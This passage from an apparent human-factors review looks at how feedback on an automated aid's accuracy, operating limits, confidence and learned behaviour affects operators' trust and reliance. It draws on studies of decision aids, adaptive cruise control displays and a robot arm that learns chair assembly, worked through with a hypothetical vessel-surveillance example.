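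An overall figure can also change when the machine has not. If the aid is right about 95% of large ships and 50% of small boats, it is right in 72.5% of cases when the two are equally common. In a summer month when four in five vessels are small, the figure falls to 59%. An operator who saw only the total might think the aid had deteriorated. Showing the two groups separately would prevent this, but each figure would then depend on fewer cases. If the aid is right about 6 of 12 small boats, the true rate could be from about 25% to 75%, so it's best to show separate figures only for groups the operator would treat differently.

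### What feedback changes

An accurate figure is useful only if operators act on it, and sometimes they don't. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes studies in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for about three-quarters of a second, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. They saw an automated aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, the researchers told some of the students how many errors they and the aid had made.

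The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. They earned $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

These students received their feedback once, after the task was over. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, then tested continuous feedback. According to a summary by Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, disuse disappeared when participants continuously saw how the aid's performance compared with their own, even when they could not see its individual decisions. A running comparison lets people discover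 that the aid is better while they still have time to get used to the idea. To provide one, a system has to record the operator's answer before she sees the machine's. This takes extra time on every case, so a designer could do it for only a sample of cases.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested feedback after every decision. Eighty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors, judging from the lengths of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. Everyone received feedback during training. They then made 200 decisions with the aid, and half of each group continued to see "you were right" or "you were wrong" after each one. Because there were only two possible answers, this feedback also showed them whether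 the aid had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone can tell faulty products from good ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The percentages below are rough conversions from d′ that assume an inspector without such a bias.

| | With the 90% aid | With the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants working alone | 1.79 (81% right) | 1.79 (81% right) |
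| With the aid, no feedback | 2.00 (84%) | 1.60 (79%) |
| With the aid and feedback | 2.48 (89%) | 1.61 (79%) |
| Aid working alone | 2.60 (90%) | 1.05 (70%) |

Without feedback, even the good aid did not make participants significantly better than they were alone. With feedback, they did almost as well as the good aid itself. The poor aid made them worse with or without feedback, and across both aids feedback made people follow the advice more. Wiczorek and Meyer think participants should have ignored the poor aid. That is too strict if its mistakes were independent of theirs, because an ideal inspector could then have used it to get about 84% right instead of 81%. Either way, telling participants after each of 200 decisions whether they had been right did not teach them how much weight to give the poor aid.

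The experiment also tested the idea that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. After training, participants rated their trust in the good aid at 3.35 out of 5, about the same as their confidence in their own decisions (3.48), even though the aid was much better. More confident participants did not follow the aid less. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people see the task as teamwork and want to contribute, whether or not their contribution helps.

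The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that feedback increased trust. Trust in the good aid averaged 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without it. Feedback changed how people used the aid but did not detectably change how much they said they trusted it.

Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, asked whether people benefit more from feedback about the machine or about their own performance. Two groups of ten identified targets with an aid whose reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time. The group that received feedback on the automation adjusted its estimates of reliability sooner, especially after large and long changes. Trust ratings and task performance did not differ, but a study this small could easily have missed a real effect. The result suggests that operators of learning automation would notice a change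 sooner if they received feedback about the machine. With feedback only about their own results, they have to work out which of their successes were due to the machine.

Judging performance feedback by trust ratings alone would therefore be risky. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) still describes it as unclear how closely people's reported trust matches their actual use of automation.

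### False alarms and misses

A machine that looks for something can make two kinds of error. The vessel aid raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless ship, and it misses when it fails to flag a smuggler. The operator can catch false alarms by checking the flagged ships, but to catch misses she has to look through the unflagged ones. She can't tell from a single overall accuracy percentage which of these to do.

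Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used an aid that illustrates the difference. The aid searched sonar images for naval mines and had two settings. Half of the images contained a mine. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's error counts.

| | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 images | 6 | 12 |
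| Missed mines per 100 images | 11 | 5 |
| Verdicts that are right | 83% | 83% |
| Alarms that are right | 87% | 79% |
| "No mine" verdicts that are right | 80% | 88% |

An operator who knew only the 83% would treat both settings the same way. But on the low setting, one in five "no mine" verdicts is wrong, so she should recheck the images the aid has passed. On the high setting, she needs to be more careful with the aid's alarms.

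The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common the target is. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, the high setting would find 90 of the 100 mines in 10,000 images but also raise 2,376 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be right. It would still classify 76% of all images correctly. An aid that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly but find no mines. Operators should therefore see how many alarms were right and how many targets the machine missed, measured in conditions like their own.

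Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore true alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which publicising how trustworthy an alarm was reduced this effect.

Knocton and colleagues tested what happens when people know which setting the aid is on. Their 70 participants worked through 100 images on each setting, without feedback on their decisions in these blocks. Half were told beforehand whether the false alarm rate was high or low, with a percentage for each.

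The informed group trusted the aid more, and its setting affected them less. When the aid raised more alarms, the uninformed participants became readier to report a mine, even though mines were no more common. The informed group's readiness hardly changed. But knowing the setting did not significantly improve participants' ability to find mines, and the aid had little to offer even those who understood it because it was no better at the task than they were. Participants in both groups judged 81% of images correctly on the low setting and 82% on the high one, compared with 84% in their second block without the aid.

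The information was also wrong. The script gave the false alarm rate as 12% or 24% "of the trials", but these are percentages of the images without a mine. Across all images the rates were 6% and 12%, so the researchers told participants to expect twice as many false alarms as they would get. The informed group still trusted the aid more, which suggests that people may welcome any explanation of a machine's errors, even an inaccurate one. To avoid the same mistake, a display can give counts with a stated total, such as "12 false alarms in 50 images without a mine".

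### When the outcome arrives late or never

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer for every case. But the surveillance operator may wait weeks to find out whether a ship was smuggling, and for most ships she will never know.

Late results distort the aid's reported accuracy when easy cases are settled first. A radio call may clear a harmless fishing boat within an hour, while confirming that another vessel was carrying contraband takes a month. A running total of this week's flags will then contain mostly false alarms and make the aid look worse than it is. The display can avoid this by counting only cases old enough for nearly all of their results to have arrived, and by showing how many are still open. It should also assign each result to the version that made the verdict, so that late reports of an old version's mistakes don't count against a retrained one.

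Missing results are harder to deal with, because the cases with known outcomes are rarely typical. If the aid flags 100 ships, patrols might visit 40 of them and find smugglers on 30. Reporting that 75% of flags are right could mislead, because if the operator sent the patrols to the most suspicious ships, the remaining flags may be much less accurate. Depending on how many of the 60 unvisited ships carry smugglers, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

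Those visits don't show how many smugglers the aid missed among the 900 ships it did not flag. To estimate that number, patrols have to check some of those ships at random. Even if they check 90 and find no smugglers, there could still be up to about 30 among the 900, using the usual 95% limit. Random checks take patrol boats away from ships that look suspicious, so an organization may decide to do only a few. If so, the display should show that the miss rate is uncertain, because operators could read a blank space as a rate of zero.

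People who aren't told how well an aid performs may also hold on to an old opinion of it. *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which trust in an aid fell throughout 300 trials, even after the aid had become 100% reliable. Participants received no direct feedback on performance, and the paper suggests that people who start with a bad aid may give up on it and stop checking whether it has improved. Trust rose in a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70% to 100% reliability, so the poor start may matter as much as the lack of feedback.

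When developers cannot learn the true outcome, they can still test the aid on old cases with known answers or have experienced analysts review a random sample of its verdicts. The analysts can be wrong too, so the display should describe the result as agreement with analysts. If the only available check is whether operators accepted the aid's advice, the display should report that directly, as in "Operators accepted 85% of flags." This figure describes the operators' behavior, so it will rise if they come to trust the aid too much, even if the aid stays the same.

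## Showing what the machine is doing and how close it is to its limits

The vessel aid's record can be accurate and still mislead the operator about the ship in front of her. If the retrained aid is right about 95% of ships with a good radar track and 60% of ships with a patchy one, and one track in seven is patchy, its record will show 90% accuracy. That figure is too low for ships with good tracks and too high for ships with patchy ones. Separate figures would help only if she also had state feedback showing which kind of track each ship has.

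### Warning of a failure or showing the margin

The simplest state feedback is a warning when the machine reaches a limit. In *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies*, Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2008) warned drivers when adaptive cruise control could no longer brake hard enough. The warnings paired an icon with a sound, a vibrating seat, a pulse of the brakes or all three. Designers who favour this approach, known as display by exception, argue that constant information would distract people from their main task.

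A warning can leave the operator little time to act, and between warnings she learns nothing about how well the machine is working. The alternative is a continuous display of the margin between current conditions and the machine's limits. Suppose tests show that the vessel aid's output becomes unreliable once the radar has lost a ship for 30 seconds. A warning would appear only at 30 seconds, whereas a continuous display would show the gaps in the track growing from 5 seconds to 12 and then 25 as a squall approached, so the operator could check the ship while the track was still usable. After a few squalls, she might also learn to expect problems in bad weather. The display would then have improved her mental model as well as her situation awareness, though the improvement in her mental model is harder to demonstrate.

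### A display of cruise control's limits

Most of the evidence for continuous displays of this kind comes from Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee's work on adaptive cruise control. In an early study, *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, Seppelt, Lees and Lee found that drivers relied on the system more in heavy traffic than in rain. In traffic they also became slower to respond when the car ahead braked.

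Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, then designed a display to help. It showed a single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen, and three quantities controlled the shape:

- Time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, set its vertical position. The shape sank as the gap closed.
- Time to collision, which is the same distance divided by the difference in speed, set its height. The shape grew taller as a collision came nearer.
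- The difference in speed set its width.

A driver doing 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car doing 20, has a headway of 1.2 seconds and would hit that car in 6 seconds if neither changed speed. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was gaining on the other car or matching its speed, and became a trapezoid when the other car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the system's limits, so a shape that crossed them meant the driver's car needed more braking than the cruise control could provide.

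The cruise control could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. In the traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than this. In the most severe event, it braked at 0.75 g for one second, slowing by about 7.4 metres per second. The cruise control would need nearly three seconds to slow as much, and the gap would shrink meanwhile. In the rain drives, the radar lost the car ahead for between half a second and five seconds, and the cruise control sped up. The display faded from yellow to grey to indicate rain, and its shape froze when the radar failed.

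Twenty-four people, half of them with the display, each drove for 20 minutes in four conditions, with and without cruise control, in traffic and in rain. In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner, and about equally fast whether the failure was mild or severe. Drivers without it took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. The drivers without the display had five collisions, and those with it had none. If each collision was equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group about one time in 16, so the collision count alone is weak evidence, and the braking results are stronger.

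Drivers with the display also switched the system off before the worst braking events more often. Seppelt and Lee grouped drivers' takeovers into clusters, one of which consisted mainly of these early interventions in traffic. Eight of them came from drivers with the display and two from drivers without it. But the display didn't generally prevent late interventions in traffic, which were about as common with it (34) as without it (31).

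In rain the display made no significant difference to how drivers handled failures, partly because they mostly turned the cruise control off and so experienced few failures. The fading colour also made it harder to see that the shape had frozen, which was the real sign of a failure. A more general problem is that the display and the cruise control depended on the same radar, so when the radar lost the car ahead, the display could not show how close that car was. Designers should identify which failures would disable the display along with the machine, and give the operator a separate indication of those.

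### Did drivers understand more?

Seppelt and Lee inferred better understanding from how drivers braked and switched the system off, without testing their mental models directly. However, they told every driver to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus for doing so, and the display had a line at about 1.5 seconds. Drivers could have used it as a gauge of following distance without learning anything about the cruise control. The display also made their following distances more consistent when they drove manually, which fits this explanation. Seppelt and Lee argue that the instruction is unlikely to have favoured the display because both groups received it, but only the group with the display had a line to follow.

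The abstract suggests that informing drivers may be more effective than warning them. This experiment couldn't show that, because it compared the display with no display, not with a warning.

In the doctoral dissertation *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) addressed understanding more directly. The central hypothesis was that drivers who can see how a system's performance is changing relative to its limits will form accurate mental models and calibrated trust. Seppelt modelled how a driver's understanding contributes to failures in using cruise control, and used the model to predict how the driver would respond to feedback. The dissertation also examined the benefits and drawbacks of giving continuous feedback through sound as well as vision. Seppelt wanted the feedback to cover the system's purpose, process and performance (what it is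 for, how it works and how well it is doing) in relation to the current situation.

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports two simulator experiments with 48 drivers in total. In the first, some drivers received separate warnings, while others received continuous feedback on how close the cruise control was to its limits. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on the system more appropriately, responded proactively to failures more often and understood the system better. The second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined versions of the feedback, and the combined version performed best.

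This is the best evidence here that continuous feedback can improve drivers' mental models as well as their reactions. But a continuous display also contains more information than a warning, so the benefit could come from the content rather than the timing. Someone who read a good explanation of the limits and then received only warnings might do as well. It is also unclear whether drivers would keep their understanding after months on the road, where failures are rare. In the 2006 experiment, drivers could meet 44 failures in a single 20-minute drive, which gave them far more opportunities to learn what the shape meant. Seppelt and Lee, however, expect the display to help more when failures are rare, because drivers then become complacent. Both effects are plausible, and only longer trials with rare failures could show which is larger.

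### More feedback without more understanding

Stanton and Young (2006), in *Automatic Intelligent Cruise Control*, tested drivers' mental models and found no benefit from additional feedback. Their 110 participants drove on a simulated motorway for 20 minutes manually and 20 minutes with intelligent cruise control. One group heard only the system's sounds. Another also saw text messages on the instrument panel. A third heard the sounds and saw the messages both on the panel and on a head-up display, which projects them into the driver's view of the road. The researchers also varied the amount of traffic.

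Afterwards, participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about the system and predicted what would happen next in a series of scenarios. They also explained their own actions while watching a video of their drive. Neither these three measures nor trust differed significantly between the feedback groups.

The content of the messages may explain this result. They named the system's mode, such as "cruising", "following" or "standby", and the head-up display only repeated them. Everybody had read the manual and practised beforehand, so they may already have known what the modes meant. Nobody met a dangerous situation, so they had little chance to learn about the system's limits during the drive. The study is therefore good evidence that repeating mode messages in another place doesn't teach people much, but it provides little evidence about displays of limits. With fewer than 40 people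 in each feedback group, it could also have missed a modest effect.

The amount of feedback affected how aware drivers felt. In light traffic, those with sounds alone rated their situation awareness higher than either of the other groups. In heavy traffic, those with messages on the instrument panel rated it higher than those with sounds alone. Stanton and Young recommend against showing text messages on a head-up display because they associate it with lower awareness. But they report no significant difference between the head-up display and the instrument panel alone, so this advice goes somewhat beyond their results. The ratings also measure how aware drivers felt, not what they had noticed.

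Stanton and Young suggest that future displays show the speed of the car ahead, the difference in speed or a recommended gap. This is close to what Seppelt and Lee built. Both designs relate the machine's state to the road, so the driver does not have to combine the two.

### What a confidence figure means

Cruise control has a braking limit that engineers can draw as a line. For a machine that classifies ships or images, there may be no single quantity to show, so designers often display the machine's confidence score. A machine learning model's score is not necessarily a probability, even when it lies between 0 and 100%. An operator who sees "95%" beside a flag from the vessel aid will naturally take it to mean that about 95 in 100 such flags are right, so the developers have to check the scores against outcomes.

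To do so, they group past flags by the confidence displayed and count how many in each group were right. The figures below are invented and cover 400 flags from the old version of the aid.

| Displayed confidence | Flags | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| About 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| About 60% | 100 | 54 | 54% |

If the confidence figures were well calibrated, the first and last columns would match. This aid is overconfident at every level, and the gap between the columns is largest where its stated confidence is highest.

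The harm from overstated confidence depends on how the operator uses the figure. Suppose she needs ten minutes to check a flagged track, and a patrol boat wastes two hours if she sends it to a harmless ship. If a check always reveals the mistake, it is worth making whenever the chance of a wrong flag exceeds 10/120, or about 8%. When the display shows 95% confidence, that chance appears to be only 5%, so she sends the boat without checking. Over 20 such flags, she expects one wasted patrol but gets four or five, which take nearly nine hours. Checking all 20 would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the confidence figures were too low, she would make unnecessary checks, which usually waste less time.

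Displaying 78% wherever the aid now displays 95% would correct the average but could still mislead operators about particular kinds of vessel. Suppose 125 of the 200 flags in the top row were on large ships, and 119 of those were right. The other 75 were on small boats, and 37 of those were right. The original 95% was then correct for large ships and far too high for small boats. As with the accuracy record, the developers should check the two groups separately and repeat the check for each new version.

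Useful confidence figures are well calibrated and also differ between cases, with high values mostly on correct verdicts and low values mostly on wrong ones. An aid that displayed 70% beside every flag would pass the calibration check, since 280 of its 400 flags were right, but the operator could not use the figure to decide which ships to check. The calibration check can also mislead if the developers know the outcomes only for ships that patrols chose to visit, for the same reason that those visits distort the aid's accuracy record.

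An operator cannot tell from a confidence figure alone, even an accurate one, why confidence is low. If a radar feed has failed, she can wait or use another sensor. If several models trained on the same data disagree about a type of boat, the cause may be a gap in what they have learned, and waiting will not help. With a short reason beside the number, such as "60%, patchy track", she would know which problem she has.

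### Confidence displays in use

*Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research in which a car's display showed a face with an uncertain expression and hand gestures when the automation's confidence fell. Drivers who saw the face were more likely to recognize that the automation could fail.

In their own simulator study, Gaspar and colleagues used a coloured bar to show how confident a car was that it could stay in its lane. They split sixty drivers into three groups. The first saw only that the automation was on, and then a takeover request with a sound. The second also saw the bar, and the third had both the bar and continuous sound. Five seconds before the request, one of the lane lines on the display disappeared and the bar shrank and turned yellow. Drivers also worked on a trivia task, for which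 they could earn a bonus, and the bar couldn't inform them while they were looking at the questions. The researchers expected drivers with continuous feedback to respond faster and trust the automation more. Their conclusion was more cautious, and they stressed how complex it is to bring a disengaged driver back into the task.

The scenarios were well chosen because they included a failure with a takeover request, a failure without one and a false alarm. Tests of confidence displays should include all three, because a display that works before an announced failure can still mislead people during an unannounced one. If the machine doesn't detect its mistake, its confidence may stay high.

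Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, looked for a display that would still help in silent failures. Forty-eight drivers used a simulator that could lay graphics over the view of the road. Some saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. In the staged failures, the car missed a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. A driver could notice the failure because the pedestrian had no box or because the planned path ran through the pedestrian.

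The boxes improved drivers' situation awareness most, and the statistical analysis suggests that the displays helped people take over mainly by improving awareness. The planned path increased trust most, which isn't clearly a benefit, because the car had failed to see hazards and calibrated trust might have been lower. With four display conditions and two lighting conditions, only about six drivers experienced each combination, so the comparison needs repeating.

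The principle is still useful because the display shows what the machine has detected, and the operator compares that with what she can see. The machine doesn't have to detect its own errors. The vessel aid could do the same by outlining every vessel it has processed. A radar echo without an outline would then mean that the aid had missed the ship, not that it had classified it as harmless. This works only when the operator has her own view of the scene, because she can't tell from the aid's output alone what it has missed.

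### Sight, sound and touch

A visual display can show several things at once and in detail, but people have to look at it. Seppelt and Lee found that their yellow shape left drivers with more capacity for a side task. In the rain drives, drivers took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer spoken questions about restaurants with the display and 4.1 seconds without it, and they were no less accurate with it. The difference in traffic was similar but just missed statistical significance. This is good evidence that continuous visual feedback need not overload people. However, the side task involved only listening and speaking, so the study did not test what happens when a display competes with something else people need to look at.

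People can hear a sound wherever they are looking. Sound can convey a simple change, such as a shrinking margin, but a detailed message takes time to hear. Constant sound may also irritate people or mask other sounds. In Seppelt and Lee's 2019 experiments, the display that combined sound and a picture worked well, which suggests that designers could use sound to indicate that the margin is changing and a picture to show what the change means.

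Feedback through touch suits machines that the operator already has her hands on. In the master's thesis *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil (2019) studied a steering wheel that guides the driver with gentle forces. People can respond to such forces quickly, without interpreting a display, but forces carry little information. For example, a vibrating wheel could mean that the car is leaving its lane or that the driver seems drowsy. Drivers also tend to push back when the wheel pulls in a direction they did not intend.

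Vreugdenhil therefore added curves on the road ahead that showed where the car could physically go, and which turned red if they led off the road. In a simulator experiment with 26 drivers, guidance through the wheel alone improved response time and reduced effort in avoiding obstacles. Adding the curves improved performance further and reduced conflicts between the driver and the wheel. The experiment therefore supports combining wheel guidance with the curves. It doesn't show that people learned when the guidance would fail, because the curves showed the limits of the car and the road but not those of the guidance system.

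The best channel also depends on which part of the response needs help. A sound or vibration can get someone's attention, but a visual display is better for showing them what to do next. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues explain that a driver who takes over has to look back at the road, assess the situation, decide what to do, and move their hands and feet to the controls. In their simulator study with 25 drivers, graphics laid over the road did not speed up the first reaction to a takeover request, but two of the designs, including an arrow, helped drivers choose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

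### How constant and how detailed

There is less evidence on whether to show information continuously or only on request. Stanton and Young suspect that the instrument panel worked better than the head-up display because drivers could choose when to look at it, while the projected text was always in view. Drivers with the head-up display also appeared to need more concentration in light traffic. But showing information only on request has a serious weakness, because the operator has to suspect a problem before she asks. A sensible compromise is to always show how close the machine is to its limits at the edge of the screen, and to show the explanation only when the operator clicks for it.

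Detail can also make a display harder to use, but this depends more on how the display combines information than on how much it shows. The yellow shape combined three quantities, and drivers could respond to it without working out any of them. Seppelt and Lee caution that not every complex display would have this effect. Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers, who might have had only seconds to act. The surveillance operator usually has minutes, so she can use a numerical score, especially when deciding which of several flags to check first.

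Unlike a driver, she already looks at a screen, so the margin can appear beside the relevant ship, and vibration would add little. For each flagged ship, the aid could show a small bar for the gap in the radar track, with a mark at 30 seconds, and play a quiet sound when the bar approaches the mark. The sound should play only for ships she might act on, since a busy morning could otherwise produce dozens of sounds.

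The mark needs more care than the line on a cruise control display. Engineers decide how hard a cruise control system can brake, so they know its limit, but the vessel aid's developers can only estimate the aid's limit from tests of one version. If they retrain the aid and leave the mark at 30 seconds, the operator may see a comfortable margin on a track that the new version cannot use.

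## Showing what the machine has learned and where it is unsure

State feedback can show the surveillance operator that a radar track has become patchy. She needs learning feedback to find out that the vessel aid has learned to treat every ship without a transponder signal as suspicious.

Most research on learning feedback comes from robotics, where the operator often teaches the machine by guiding a robot arm through a task or correcting its mistakes. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys this work and describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. A teacher who misjudges this will repeat lessons the robot no longer needs and skip others it still needs, so learning feedback can improve the machine as well as the operator's mental model. The surveillance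 operator is also a teacher, because the developers retrain the aid on the flags she dismisses.

### Watching behaviour change

Communication about learning is implicit when the person works out what the robot has learned by observing its behavior, without needing a separate display. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the wrong chair leg and its teacher guides it to the right one. If it reaches for the right leg next time, she concludes that it has learned from the correction. She may also feel the arm resist or yield as she moves it.

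How much she can learn this way depends on when the robot updates. Some robots update after every correction, while others collect several corrections and learn from them all at once. Habibian and colleagues point out that when a robot learns from several corrections at once, a teacher may not know which one caused the change. The vessel aid is an extreme case, with months between retrainings.

Efficient learning also conflicts with implicit feedback. Engineers try to reduce how many corrections a robot needs, but a teacher who intervenes less often sees less of what the robot has learned. If the robot requests help only when it is unsure, she also sees an unrepresentative sample of its work and could underestimate its ability.

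*Grounding Insight* (2026) reports three ways in which people misread agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent has to try actions that may not work, and observers often mistook this exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn. They also overlooked gradual improvement and underestimated how long learning takes. Finally, they often thought the agent was prioritising the wrong subgoals. Overall, observers seemed to equate learning with visible success. This could lead them to miss, for example, that an agent has learned something useful when it finds that a route is a dead end.

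*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studied what people infer about a learning agent, across two tasks and two learning algorithms. It sorted these inferences into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. Designers can use the themes as a list of what people will guess at if the display leaves it out.

### Signals taken from the learned model

The alternative is explicit communication, in which the designer shows the operator something extracted from the learned model. A neural network can have thousands of numerical settings, so the designer has to choose a summary. One approach is to build the model out of parts that people can read, such as a decision tree or a sequence of subtasks. Another is to train an ordinary network and summarize it afterwards, but this summary can leave out some of what the network does. If engineers fit a simple decision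 tree to a complicated network, an operator who studies the tree will be wrong about the network wherever the two differ.

A machine can summarise what it has learned most directly by showing what it would do in a few well-chosen situations, from which the operator infers the rule. Habibian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that shows videos of itself merging closely in front of other cars, to convey that it has learned an aggressive style. A viewer could also conclude that the car had simply learned to change lanes often. Showing simple examples before complicated ones may reduce such misunderstandings. Habibian and colleagues also cite a study by Kenny and colleagues in which short videos of a system's learned behaviour helped participants predict what it would do next. Such predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than a rating, although the system in that study had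 already finished learning.

Critical states are the moments when the choice of action matters most. To find them, an algorithm compares the machine's estimate of the long-term reward for its preferred action with its estimates for the alternatives. For an arm holding a chair leg above its socket, the state is critical if the estimates are 10 points for inserting the leg and 1 for letting go. A state where the estimates are 10 points for passing to the left of a lamp and 9.8 for passing to the right is not critical. Checking a handful of critical states takes a teacher much less time than watching the whole task. But isolated moments make it hard to picture the robot's overall behaviour, so some researchers show short clips that pass through several critical states. The method also relies on the machine's own estimates of reward. If a robot has not learned that dropping a leg is a mistake,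 it will not identify that moment as critical, even though that is the moment the teacher should see.

A machine's questions can show its teacher what it has learned while also collecting information for it. For example, a robot might show two ways of moving a chair leg and ask which is better. If it chooses the pair carefully, both movements will grasp the leg in the same way but place it in different spots, so the teacher can see that the robot has learned the grasp and is unsure about the placement. If the two movements differed from start to finish, her answer might be just as useful for training, but she would learn little about what the robot knows.

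Uncertainty maps show which parts of a task the machine is unsure about. In one study, researchers wrapped inflatable pouches around the joints of a robot arm and inflated the pouches at the joint the robot was unsure how to move. For the vessel aid, the map could be a grid with vessel length along one side and radar quality along the other, shaded darker where the aid is less sure. The operator could read it at the start of a shift, before any ship appears.

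### Turning disagreement into an uncertainty signal

To draw such a map, the designer needs a measure of how unsure the machine is. One common method trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Habibian and colleagues used it in a study of their own, with a robot arm that learned to assemble a chair. It works as follows:

1. The designers set up several neural networks and start each one from different random settings.
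2. They train all the networks on the same corrections. Each correction pairs a state (where the parts of the chair are) with the action that the teacher showed. Training adjusts each network to minimize the sum of the squared differences between its actions and the teacher's.
3. In a new state, each network proposes an action, which here is the next position for the arm to reach.
4. The robot averages the proposals to choose its next position.
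5. It also calculates their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the average. If this exceeds a threshold, which was 0.45 in the study, the robot marks the state as unsure.
6. When the teacher makes another correction, the robot adds it to the data and retrains all the networks.

The example below has five networks and invented numbers. Each action is a single number, although a real arm needs one for every joint.

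| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 | −0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, −0.4 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Sum of squared distances from the average | 0.001 | 1.54 |
| Standard deviation | √(0.001 / 5), about 0.01 | √(1.54 / 5), about 0.55 |
| Mark at a threshold of 0.45 | Sure | Unsure |

The two averages are almost the same, so the arm would move to nearly the same place in both states. A teacher who only watched the arm could not tell that the networks' outputs agreed in one state and differed in the other.

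Designers can't copy the threshold unchanged to another machine, because it is in the units of this robot's actions. Suppose the vessel aid used five networks, each giving a probability that a ship was smuggling. If four of them gave 0 and one gave 1, the standard deviation would be 0.40, and a threshold of 0.45 would leave the ship unmarked. Designers should set the threshold by checking the marks against outcomes, as they would with confidence figures.

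### When the models agree and are wrong

Agreement among the networks shows only that they have learned the same thing from the same corrections. If the teacher keeps guiding the arm to the wrong leg, all five networks will learn to do the same, and the robot will mark the state as sure. An operator who carelessly dismisses flags could likewise teach every network in the vessel aid the same error.

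Gaps in the corrections can have the same effect. If the correct leg was always on the left during training, all five networks may learn to reach to the left, and they will still agree with one another when somebody puts the correct leg on the right.

The training method can also produce false agreement among the networks. Suppose there are two suitable legs, at −0.5 and 0.5, and in the same state the teacher chooses each equally often. For one correction to each leg, a network that proposes 0.5 has squared errors of 0 and 1, a total of 1. A network that proposes 0 has a squared error of 0.25 for each, a total of 0.5. Training therefore pushes every network towards 0, where there is no leg. The standard deviation of their proposals will be close to zero, even though the teacher's corrections were evenly split between the two legs.

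Training each network on a different sample of the corrections would make the networks less alike, but if all the corrections shared a mistake, every network would still learn it. Disagreement can also be harmless, for instance when some networks would go around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and both routes are clear.

For these reasons, "models agree" is a better label than "confident". A map of uncertainty should also show how many training examples each square is based on and, where developers know the outcomes, how often the machine was right. If the vessel aid's networks agree about small boats at night but have learned from only six examples, the operator should keep checking those boats.

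### The chair-assembly study

Habibian and colleagues tested whether explicit signals helped people teach the chair-building arm. Their 12 participants, eight of whom had interacted with a robot before, physically corrected the arm as it picked up wooden legs and inserted them into a base. The researchers had given the robot a little training beforehand, but not enough for it to do the task alone.

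Each participant taught the robot in three conditions, with the order balanced across participants and the robot's learning reset each time. In one condition, participants could judge what the robot had learned only from the arm's behaviour. In another, a computer screen showed a simulated arm and spheres marking the positions the robot had learned to reach, green where its uncertainty was low and red where it was high. In the third, an augmented reality headset showed the same information over the participant's view of the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the participant's wrist when the arm approached a position with high uncertainty.

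When participants could see only the robot's behaviour, they misjudged which chair leg it was trying to assemble 35% of the time, and then taught it about a part of the task it wasn't attempting. With either display, their corrections were always for the leg it was attempting. The robot's error, measured as the distance between its arm and the true locations of the chair parts, was significantly lower after teaching with the screen than with behaviour alone, and significantly lower again with the headset and wristband.

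That last difference may have arisen because the headset helped participants position the arm more precisely. A flat screen hides errors in depth, and one participant complained of having to look away from the robot to see the screen. The wristband could also have contributed, but the study did not test it separately. Better knowledge of which leg the robot was targeting can't explain the difference, because participants always identified the leg correctly with both displays.

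Participants also completed a questionnaire after each condition. The table shows how their ratings compared with those for behaviour alone.

| What participants rated | Screen | Headset and wristband |
|---|---|---|
| How well the robot learned what they wanted | Higher | No significant difference |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | No significant difference |
| Whether they could tell what it was learning | Higher | Higher |
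| How easy its feedback was to interpret | Higher | Higher |
| Preference for the condition | Higher | Higher |
| How much they adapted to the robot | No significant difference | No significant difference |

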